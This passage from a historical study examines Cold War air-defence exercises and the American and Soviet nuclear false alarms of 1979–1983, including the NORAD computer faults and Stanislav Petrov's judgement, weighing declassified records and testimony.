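SAC opposed a fourth Sky Shield in 1963 because it thought smaller regional exercises gave better and cheaper training. One such series, Top Rung, was meant to let commanders use realistic tactics under simulated war conditions, according to *Top Rung*, an entry in the University of Toronto's archive of declassified records.

Gary Odle, who controlled interceptors at Duluth from 1975 to 1976 and again in 1978, remembers the exercises there as unrealistic. In a December 2003 letter on *Stories about SAGE*, he says the attacking bombers always came in high and slow through the middle of the radar coverage and avoided its gaps. The crews had a "kill" rate of about 99 per cent, and commanders praised them. Odle thought the exercises were a sham, and he left the Air Force in 1979.

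Odle calls these exercises Snowtime. Joe Romito, who served with the Army's anti-aircraft missiles in San Francisco from 1968 to 1970, wrote on the same page in 2014 that Odle had the name wrong. Romito remembers Snowtime mainly as a test of the Army's missiles, in which bombers jammed as hard as they could and the missile units stopped a third of them at best. The University of Toronto's *Snow Time* dates the exercises to 1962–64 and 1968–69, which fits Romito's service but not Odle's. It describes them more broadly than Romito does, as training for NORAD and SAC units in air defence and strategic operations.

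Odle was writing at least 25 years after the events, in reply to an article on SAGE's weaknesses that he agreed with, and he may well have given a later exercise the wrong name. That would not discredit his account of what he saw on his screen, since a controller would know where the radar gaps were and whether the bombers flew through them. His score is also believable, because Deep River had found SAGE almost completely effective against high-flying bombers that did not jam. SAGE could score 99 per cent or do very badly, depending on how the bombers flew.

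Odle's letter is weaker evidence of why the bombers flew those routes. He believed the Air Force was not taking air defence seriously, but he does not mention seeing any orders, and safety, civil air traffic or the need to give new controllers practice could explain the same routes. The letter is good evidence that some exercises were easy, but not that anyone arranged them to flatter SAGE. It also concerns only one site in the 1970s, long after the Pentagon had closed most of the others.

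### The worldwide command computers

The World Wide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS (pronounced "Wimmex"), also drew complaints about its performance. This network of computers and communications was meant to bring warnings and intelligence to the president and senior commanders and carry their orders. The Pentagon tested its computers in a 1977 exercise called Prime Target.

*U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, Hanson's Reuter report of June 1981, describes breakdowns in service but gives no failure rates for Prime Target, overall or by command. Officials told Hanson that the network had failed in every military crisis of the previous decade. A draft GAO report attributed these failures to traffic, which peaked in a crisis and overwhelmed the circuits. In the late 1970s, lightning struck the mountain that housed NORAD's headquarters and knocked out all its computers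 for more than an hour, and some for more than twelve.

The Pentagon called the criticism exaggerated. It said NORAD had backup computers and that only five of its 87 machines belonged to WWMCCS. Other officials replied that those five received the satellite warnings, and that the outdated backups left gaps in which a real attack could go unnoticed for crucial minutes. Most of this comes from unnamed officials, and Hanson notes that the draft report gave few details of the failures during crises.

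Even these critics wanted a better network. GAO complained that after almost 30 years of using computers for command, the Pentagon had still not defined what information its commanders needed. It urged the department to design a system that would work in a crisis instead of letting the existing one "evolve". The Pentagon planned to modernise the network in four phases. NORAD kept using the WWMCCS computers it had been forced to adopt.

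### Repairs and refusals

The jamming of 1956 and 1957 led to a crash programme to modify the radars. Tests in the autumn of 1958 showed that the modifications worked, but money for them came slowly. By the end of 1962 the Air Force had modified only 25 of the 135 height-finding radars on its list, and had installed none of the 124 improved radars meant to cover gaps at low altitude. It had reduced its order for the low-altitude radars partly to pay for the Backup Interceptor Control system (BUIC).

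The radio links to the interceptors were vulnerable too. Directional antennas costing about $23 million would have protected them, but McNamara put the purchase on hold in August 1961. The Air Force failed to reverse the decision because the Defense Department had ruled out further upgrades to SAGE, which is partly why the system performed badly. NORAD warned that it could no longer be sure of controlling its weapons under heavy jamming.

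The dates also make it hard to attribute the cuts to the exercises. The Air Force cancelled the Super Combat Centers in March 1960, six months before the first Sky Shield. McNamara proposed the first closures in November 1962, when the Joint Chiefs already had results from the exercises, so those results may have had some influence. Doubts about performance did affect new purchases. The Air Force secretary, Eugene Zuckert, told Congress in 1963 that McNamara had declined to fund a new interceptor partly because he was unsure how effective it would be. But poor tracking was probably not the reason for closing direction centers, since twelve of them stayed open with the same computers.

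Poor results often led to no corrective action. When GAO reviewed the armed forces' joint exercises, it found no systematic procedure for acting on the lessons, and problems that one exercise in Europe had exposed recurred in later ones.

SAC made better use of Sky Shield. Johnson (2025) argues in *Operation Sky Shield* that the exercises exposed the weakness of the high-altitude formations SAC had used since the Second World War. SAC switched to single bombers flying low, strengthened its existing aircraft for low flight and dropped plans for new high-altitude bombers. If Soviet bombers had also flown low and alone, the defenders would probably have stopped fewer than a quarter of them.

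## Official inquiries: the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

SAC could test SAGE by sending bombers against it to see how many got through, but the missile warning network could not be tested with real missiles fired at the United States. The best evidence of how that network behaved under pressure comes from its false alarms and the inquiries that followed.

In the worst false alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers reported missiles that no sensor had detected. The false alarm of October 1960, by contrast, began with real echoes from the rising moon. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, these were reported to NORAD as a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent.

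### How often officers had to decide

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences at each of the three levels, from the duty officers' missile display conference up to the missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
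| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences dealt with things like a heat source that resembled a rocket, or a change in a sensor's position. Their number rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in early 1980, and the senators do not explain why. This practice probably helped officers recognise harmless signals, but it may also have made them careless. In a State Department (1979) memorandum, Marshal Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet policy, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

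Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and falsely reported a missile launch and an impact. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom heard that a submarine had launched a missile off the Oregon coast. He told Brzezinski that the experience had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

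The other real object was a Soviet missile, one of four submarine missiles that Soviet forces launched near the Kuril Islands on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, as part of their training. Odom (1980) explained to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that launches there were not unusual. However, the area that one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

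### 9 November 1979

NORAD was using a simulated Soviet attack to test its new computer system, 427M. On 9 November 1979, the simulation got into the live warning display, and the computers automatically passed it on to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, sent President Carter a detailed account. Odom (1979) wrote in *NORAD False Alarm* that the president should have a chance to read it, "if only for the record".

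NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming missiles launched from submarines. A headline on a later National Security Archive posting gives the total as 1,400 missiles of all kinds. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began alerting other commands, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

Some sensors reported directly to SAC and the Pentagon, so officers there were able to notice within a minute that the data did not fit a real attack. NORAD's staff found the same inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing.

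Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data, which the computers transmitted for three minutes, first appeared. The different starting points may explain the difference. According to the National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. This contradicts the other accounts, and the headline may be missing the word "no".

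NORAD sent up ten interceptors, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews were put on heightened alert, and Kimball (2019) describes a full alert of both forces. Brown's report to Carter states that nobody activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any increase in nuclear alert. Brown had a warning system to defend, but his report was top secret and written within two weeks of the alarm, so he is probably the better source on what orders the forces received.

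According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had passed into the live display in a way that nobody could explain, so newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

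NORAD had seen the danger of testing on a live system before the alarm. Its officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and told Carter that this had eliminated the chance of a recurrence.

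Test data passed as real twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March a computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, processed a simulated target as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position after receiving a mistaken instruction. A general was monitoring each test. For the second, the participants had received 72 hours' notice and were on an open voice line, so they recognised the error immediately. No forces reacted to either. Brown's new precautions did not stop test data from getting through, but they made it much easier to recognise.

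### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the alternate command center in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody took any action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault returned six days later. Hart and Goldwater put the first warning at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. They also give the order of events, but most of the times come from Brown's declassified report to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), and Budura's declassified NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). Budura's clock times differ by whole hours, but the intervals between them agree closely with Brown's.

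| Minutes after SAC's first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 before | The Pentagon's display shows missiles that it classes as no threat |
| 0 | SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sounds a klaxon, and bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2 to 6 | SAC's display clears, NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything, and the crews stop their engines but stay on board |
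| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; soon the display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 14 to 24 | NORAD judges the data false and turns off its outgoing data lines |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the meeting to a threat assessment conference |
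| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| About 28 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers told the senators' investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the numbers differed between posts. Brown told Carter that duty officers had known from the beginning that it was probably a false alarm.

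That makes the threat assessment conference at minute 24 hard to understand. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered precautions, including the take-off of the Pacific Command's aircraft. The senators place the take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Budura's times put it about two minutes before NORAD's formal report, but after NORAD had judged the data false. The aircraft stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, taxied into position but did not take off.

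### 6 June

After the first alarm, engineers installed software that they hoped would catch the error if it happened again. They also set the computers up exactly as they had been on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater say the engineers did this to reproduce the fault and find its source.

On the afternoon of 6 June they succeeded, but the new software did not stop the false data from going out. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's display showed six and the Maryland center's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC sounded the klaxon again, and its crews started their engines while the Pentagon held a missile display conference. A minute and a half after that, NORAD reported that there was no attack, and the conference ended 30 seconds later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

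In a White House note to Brzezinski the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom reported that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move. GAO's report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June, but this appears to be a mistake, since Odom, Brown and Budura all describe a lower-level response.

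NORAD then switched to its backup computer, which used different hardware and software and lacked some of the displays for assessing an attack in detail.

### How the 2s got into the messages

The fault lay between NORAD's main computers and the lines to the other command posts, where a small computer turned warning data into messages for SAC, the Pentagon, the Maryland center and Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. It sent messages constantly so each recipient could check that its line was working. The designers gave these test messages the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles when there was no attack.

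A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros in the missile counts with 2s. Both the digits affected and the recipients who got the wrong counts were random. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and the recipient's display would show two missiles or two hundred.

NORAD's own screen received its data by a route that bypassed the small computer, so the false numbers never appeared there. NORAD also had no display of its outgoing messages. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's staff could truthfully say they had no sign of a launch, but they could not see what SAC was seeing or work out why.

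The chip cost 46 cents. Engineers found silver tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses, including one by its manufacturer, Texas Instruments, ruled the tarnish out as the cause. The chip explanation is not quite complete. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Hart and Goldwater say that NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June, so Brown may have meant later tests. A chip that inserted 2s also does not obviously account for the six missiles on the Pentagon's display or the 9,000 in Maryland.

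GAO attributed the June alarms to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. This seems a better explanation than the failed chip alone, because any large system will contain parts that fail. This chip's failure looked like a nuclear attack because NORAD sent out blank attack warnings all day and had no way to detect when a fault had filled them in.

### The call Brzezinski remembered

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to match to any of them. In a 1996 memoir, Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, repeated Brzezinski's account. Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and make sure SAC was getting its aircraft off the ground. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone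 to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates adds that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, so the National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the calls to 9 November 1979. A newspaper report from the time, which survives in summary as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), says that officials did not think the alarm urgent enough to notify top government or military leaders. The officials may have been hiding the call, as the National Security Archive suspects, or there may have been no call that day.

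Kimball dates the story to 3 June 1980. The hour fits better, and 2,200 is close to the numbers on the displays that night, but the exercise tapes do not fit because nobody was running a simulation. According to a National Security Archive headline, Odom monitored the Pentagon's conference call that night and found it "eerie". If he joined at the threat assessment conference, as he had in October, NORAD had already judged the data false, which leaves little time for two calls with rising numbers.

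The documents show Odom receiving a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, but that call was about a single missile. Brzezinski, or Gates in retelling the story, may have combined several alarms. The calls may well have happened in some form, but the story is too uncertain to show how close any particular alarm came to reaching the president.

### Did people judge correctly?

Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. In their view, "the total system worked properly" because people had recognized that the computers' information was false and prevented any irrevocable action. Brown had reached much the same conclusion about the November 1979 alarm, praising a design that let human judgment override computer mistakes.

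GAO took a more serious view than the senators, reporting in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Its head, Bowsher (1985), testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither document describes a dangerous step that the senators had missed, so GAO and the senators disagreed mostly about how to judge the same events.

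The timings support the senators' account of what officers believed, but they reflect less well on what officers did. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer raised the level of the conference after NORAD had judged the data false. On 6 June SAC sent its crews to their aircraft because of a fault it had seen three days earlier, and kept them there for 13 minutes after a conference had ended with a finding of no attack. Nobody seems to have believed in the missiles for long, but officers continued the missile-warning procedures that the computers had started, even after overriding the computers' conclusion.

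SAC's part in this has a good defence. As Brown explained to Carter, SAC took these precautions even when it knew the data were ambiguous. A submarine-launched missile could destroy a bomber on the ground within minutes, and a crew that had started its engines could shut them down again. Hart and Goldwater called the step prudent and pointed out that senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber attacked. This reasoning justifies the first klaxon on 3 June. It is weaker for the second alert, and it does not explain why an officer who wanted to end a false alarm had to use a procedure that launched aircraft.

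Precautions could also alarm the other side. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Shulman thought the reply unreasonable and asked whether Americans would not worry if the Soviet Union had sent up a dozen aircraft because of a false alert. In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning system and respond with an alert of their own. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

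None of the alarms came during a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have been quicker to send the bombers into the air in a crisis. The Pentagon had also recently made launch under attack part of its war plans, which left less time to sort out a confusing display.

The senators worried more about missing a real attack. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with real missiles that arrived behind a stream of false ones. A checklist would help under such pressure, but they doubted that anyone could write one for every situation, and they left open whether officers had enough training to know when to depart from it. Brown similarly told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause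 people to ignore a real one.

All these verdicts come from inside the government, where some officials wanted to limit outside scrutiny. Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would make its repairs with as little publicity as possible. In June 1980 Odom suggested discussing an investigating commission with Brown. But in another memorandum, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he opposed an outside study of NORAD because it could lead to "debates we cannot win" about weaknesses in the command system. Hart and Goldwater relied less on the Pentagon's account, since Hart visited NORAD and their staff went to SAC, but most of what they learned came from the officers whose work they were judging.

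### What changed

Brown told Carter on 7 June that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. He had been able to blame the November alarm on a testing mistake, but this time the equipment had failed. The repairs began in June.

- NORAD got the separate test site that it had asked for before the November alarm. The site began work on 29 September 1980. The Pentagon approved it in less than two months, when such approvals normally took 12 to 18.
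- Engineers changed the format of the test messages, which now reported only the condition of the line and had no space for a number of missiles. If NORAD sent a message that did contain missile numbers, an alarm would sound at NORAD.
- NORAD's staff got a display of everything they were sending to the other command posts. New programs checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, and NORAD's commander had to release every warning.
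- SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the data that came directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Budura describes the new rule as a wait for either NORAD's confidence in the warning or direct sensor data.
- The command centers kept voice lines open at all times, so that officers could quickly identify a false display.

According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), the Pentagon also sent the commands a clarifying message on 12 June and held a conference call the next day to make sure they understood the new procedures. Technicians at NORAD meanwhile checked more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires and corrected the wiring errors they found.

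The change to SAC's instructions probably mattered most. Better messages would prevent a repeat of the June fault, but the new instructions would also help with faults nobody had foreseen. Their value depended on having two independent sources to compare. Bowsher testified in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command centers processed data differently and so could reach different assessments from the same information. Two displays might therefore disagree merely because of their software. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences.

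False reports also continued. Bowsher said that NORAD had corrected the faults behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980 but was still working on others.

### Why the old computers stayed

Nobody in these inquiries proposed doing without computers. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States could not provide missile warning without them. GAO wanted the Pentagon to replace NORAD's computers with better ones, and had first recommended this in September 1978, more than a year before the November 1979 alarm.

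The 427M system, which had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, should have reached initial operation in 1976. By 1981 the date had slipped to November of that year, and the Air Force's inspector general put the extra cost at $80 million to $100 million. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use the standard computers of the worldwide command network, which were not designed for real-time work. NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning because the machines lacked the capacity.

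The two inquiries disagreed about who was to blame for the delays. Hart and Goldwater blamed federal purchasing rules, which treated warning computers like payroll computers, and they wanted an exemption. GAO replied that the purchase of 427M had taken a normal 34 months and that most of the delay had come afterwards, when eight contractors worked under four separate Air Force offices with unsuitable equipment. The purchasing law was named after Jack Brooks, the congressman who had requested GAO's report, so he had an interest in the answer. But GAO had already identified the divided management and unsuitable equipment as causes in 1978, before anyone connected the law with the false alarms, and the Air Force's inspector general agreed with GAO.

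The replacement ran late as well. In 1981 NORAD expected new missile warning computers to be fully working in 1988. The Pentagon told Congress in 1982 that they would be ready by 1987, but by 1985 it was saying 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) gave 1996 as the completion date for the whole modernisation. The Air Force had told Congress that the modernisation would cost $1.58 billion, but GAO expected it to cost more than $1.9 billion.

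The Air Force was keeping to its schedule partly by postponing or relaxing requirements for the new equipment. For one set of displays, it accepted a delay of about 15 seconds in switching between critical screens, although the specification had allowed only two. Engineers also simulated nine different attacks, and each produced more messages than the new communications computers could process. They proposed sorting messages by priority and handling the newest first, which made the load manageable in the simulation.

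Responsibility also remained divided. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater had urged the Pentagon to put the management of missile warning under one commander. They also wanted to keep deciding whether an attack was real separate from responding to it, although they admitted there had been little formal study of the question. In 1991 several Air Force commands were still managing the new computers by consensus, and GAO was still asking for one person to take charge.

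## Testimony and technical reconstruction: the Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Researchers have little evidence about the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 beyond the memories of Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, and a general's memoir. The American false alarms, by contrast, produced memoranda, logs and two published inquiries. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent. Researchers can still check parts of Petrov's story against the satellites' orbits and other insiders' accounts of the chain of command.

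### What Petrov reported

Petrov was in charge of a shift at Serpukhov-15, the control center for the Soviet Oko early-warning satellites, about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. In one of his more detailed accounts, the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that a siren sounded shortly after midnight and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and its message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

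According to Podvig, the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also found no confirmation of a launch in the picture the satellites transmitted. Petrov told the command center above his own that the alarm was false, then had to wait to find out whether he was right. He told the BBC that after 23 minutes nothing had happened, and he knew that real missiles would have landed by then.

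Some accounts say Petrov kept the warning to himself. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report it, but later in the article he describes telephoning army headquarters about a malfunction. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says he took no action. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) says he called his commanders, as does Podvig. Most of this disagreement is probably due to loose wording, since Petrov did report to his superiors but told them that the computer was wrong.

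### Why he doubted the computer

Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false vary from one account to the next. Forden and colleagues drew on an account he had given by 2000. Podvig's 2025 paper relies on the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov in 2006 and published a book in 2009. GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) uses an interview from 2016, the year before Petrov died.

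| Account | Why Petrov doubted the warning | What he could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Forden and colleagues, 2000 | Nobody starts a war with five missiles | Not mentioned |
| Hoffman, 2009, as Podvig summarises him | A surprise attack was unlikely, five missiles were too few, and the system was new and known to give false alarms | The satellites' picture did not confirm a launch |
| BBC, 2013 | The alert seemed suspiciously strong and clear | Other operators had registered no missiles |
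| GBH, 2016 interview | Gut feeling more than logic; Americans probably did not want war either | Other satellites seemed to confirm the attack |

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed too few missiles for a real attack. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) calls this his main reason, and Korducki adds that Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds. The reasoning was sensible, but it would not have exposed every false alarm. In June 1980 SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles, and an officer who judged by numbers alone would have had to take the warning seriously. Such an officer could also have dismissed a real attack that began with a few missiles.

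Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks before the computer would report it, and that he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. The computer's high confidence therefore made him more suspicious of the new system. He did not dislike machines in general. He told GBH that he had felt lucky to be working with satellites and the latest technology, and he described himself to the BBC as one of the center's technical specialists.

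Many accounts add that ground radar showed nothing, which is true but can hardly have helped Petrov decide. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the Soviet radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning, about half of a missile's flight time, so they would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes even if the missiles had been real. GBH reports that Petrov made up his mind after five minutes, before the radars could confirm his judgement.

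The BBC article may explain how radar got into the story. It mentions "satellite radar operators" who told Petrov that they had registered no missiles. The satellites had no radar. According to Podvig's history of the warning system, they carried infrared and visible-light sensors, and some smaller telescopes gave operators a second, wide-angle view. The people who advised Petrov were probably watching that view. He said they were only a support service, and that the rules required him to base his decision on the computer. If he remembered the rules correctly, he broke them by giving weight to the operators' observations.

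GBH's statement about the other satellites is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. It is the reporter's paraphrase of a conversation held 33 years after the event, and no other account of Petrov's reasoning includes it. Forden and colleagues say that the satellites took turns watching the American missile fields, so most of the others could not have confirmed anything. The statement is probably a mistake, either by Petrov or in the retelling.

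Petrov's claim that he relied on his gut is easier to accept. He told the BBC that he had never been sure and put the odds at 50-50, so his reasons for doubt evidently did not settle the matter for him. He told GBH that he had said to himself that he would not be the cause of a third world war, which suggests that he also weighed the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### How sunlight could look like five missiles

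An Oko satellite detected missiles using a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor. The sensor could pick out a burning rocket motor against the blackness of space, but not against the surface of the Earth. The designers therefore used elongated orbits from which a satellite would view the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a missile would soon rise above the edge and be visible against space.

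Forden and colleagues point to another advantage of this grazing view. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud had to pass through a great deal of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared. This removed most of the natural glare that might have hidden a missile or been mistaken for one.

They then worked out the positions of the satellite, the missile field and the sun when the siren sounded. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearly at the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, where it was dark. It was pointed across the Arctic at the United States, where it was still daytime. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have reached the sun.

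Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions. But when light strikes some surfaces at a shallow angle, it reflects at the same angle on the far side, as it does from a mirror or a calm lake. The satellite was on the far side, so high clouds over Montana, if there were any, could have sent a concentrated beam towards it. Such clouds would have been above most of the atmosphere, so the light would have passed through much less air that could absorb it. The sun's path shifts with the seasons, and the alignment was possible around the autumn equinox, which had fallen three days earlier. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted one launch after another.

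The alignment of the satellite and the sun is the established part of this explanation. Anyone with the satellite's orbit can recalculate it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two had lined up at that moment by chance. The clouds are an inference, which Forden and colleagues call a guess, and they cite no weather observations from Montana. Both the mirror-like reflection and the idea that five patches of cloud produced the five reported launches depend on those clouds.

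The Soviet investigation supports the general explanation but does not confirm the details. According to Podvig, it reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting. This is consistent with the cloud theory, since clouds could have reflected light that the software then misclassified as a missile. Podvig took the finding from a 1993 memoir by Yuri Votintsev, the general in charge of the missile warning forces. Podvig was also one of the three people who proposed the cloud theory, so his later papers are not independent support for it.

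### The investigation and the blame

The military set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him the scapegoat because the alternative was to admit that flawed equipment had been rushed into service. He told the BBC that a few days after the alarm he received an official reprimand for mistakes in his logbook, but not for his decision.

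The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* gives a harsher version, in which his decision embarrassed his superiors, the army denied him promotions and reassigned him, and he retired early. Petrov himself said in other interviews that nobody had forced him out. The logbook reprimand is the more believable punishment, since he described it himself and it makes a less dramatic story. The commission's opinion of him is unknown, because nobody outside Russia seems to have seen its report.

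There is better evidence that the equipment was not ready. Podvig's history describes years of spacecraft failures and software problems. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that exploded if the satellite lost contact with the ground. This destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The system began limited operation in 1978, and the military formally accepted it in December 1982, nine months before Petrov's alarm.

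The warning system was also short of satellites. Podvig (2003) says in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that watching the American missile fields around the clock required up to nine satellites in highly elliptical orbits, although four could provide some coverage. Forden and colleagues say nine were in place, but Podvig's 2025 paper counts seven in operation in September 1983. His list of launches supports the lower figure. One satellite failed to reach its working orbit that July, and another self-destructed in August.

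The military put the system on duty while it was still unreliable, though "rushed" may be the wrong word for a system that took ten years to get from its first satellite to formal acceptance. Petrov and his colleagues knew it was unreliable, which is one reason he was willing to disbelieve its warning.

### A view from another angle

On 29 March 1984, six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union launched an early-warning satellite into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Its position over the eastern Atlantic gave it a very different view of the American missile fields from that of the earlier satellites. Sunlight reflected off a cloud towards one position would miss the other, so at least one satellite would have a clear view at any moment.

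The new geostationary satellite was a good remedy for the flaw that Forden and colleagues describe, and they treat its timing, six months after the alarm, as support for their theory. That support is modest. Podvig lists an attempt to use a geostationary orbit in 1975, so the idea predates the alarm, and six months is a short time to plan and prepare a satellite. The satellite also made the whole system less fragile, because with it, one or two satellites in highly elliptical orbits were enough for some coverage. The alarm may have sped up the launch of a satellite that the military already wanted.

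The addition did not provide dual phenomenology, because both satellites detected infrared light and the same sensor or software fault could have caused errors in both. Only the radars worked on a different principle, and they needed the extra 15 minutes. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out rare reflections.

The Soviet Union planned to keep using warning satellites. In 1979 it had ordered a new type that could detect missiles against the Earth's surface, so it would not need the grazing view, but trouble with Oko delayed the work and the first one did not fly until 1991. Russia kept eight or nine of the warning satellites in orbit until 1996.

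### Would anyone have launched?

Petrov told the BBC he had known that nobody would be able to correct any mistake he made. The BBC article adds that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear response and that, in the climate of 1983, retaliation would have been almost certain. The think tank Chatham House lists the alarm among cases of near nuclear use. Podvig thinks the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated", mainly because other officers had the same warning and because several more steps were needed before Soviet leaders could have fired missiles in response.

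Serpukhov-15 was near the bottom of the chain of command. It reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the main command center of the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. In 2000 Forden and colleagues thought that the computer might have sent its warning to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered officers there calling him to ask for information. Podvig now thinks that the warning went up the whole chain automatically and that Petrov's assessment followed it. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors.

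If the General Staff had believed the warning, the procedure as Podvig reconstructs it would have had four more stages:

1. The duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call that included the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which switched on the equipment for passing a launch order to the missiles. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out such an order.
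3. The General Staff would wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

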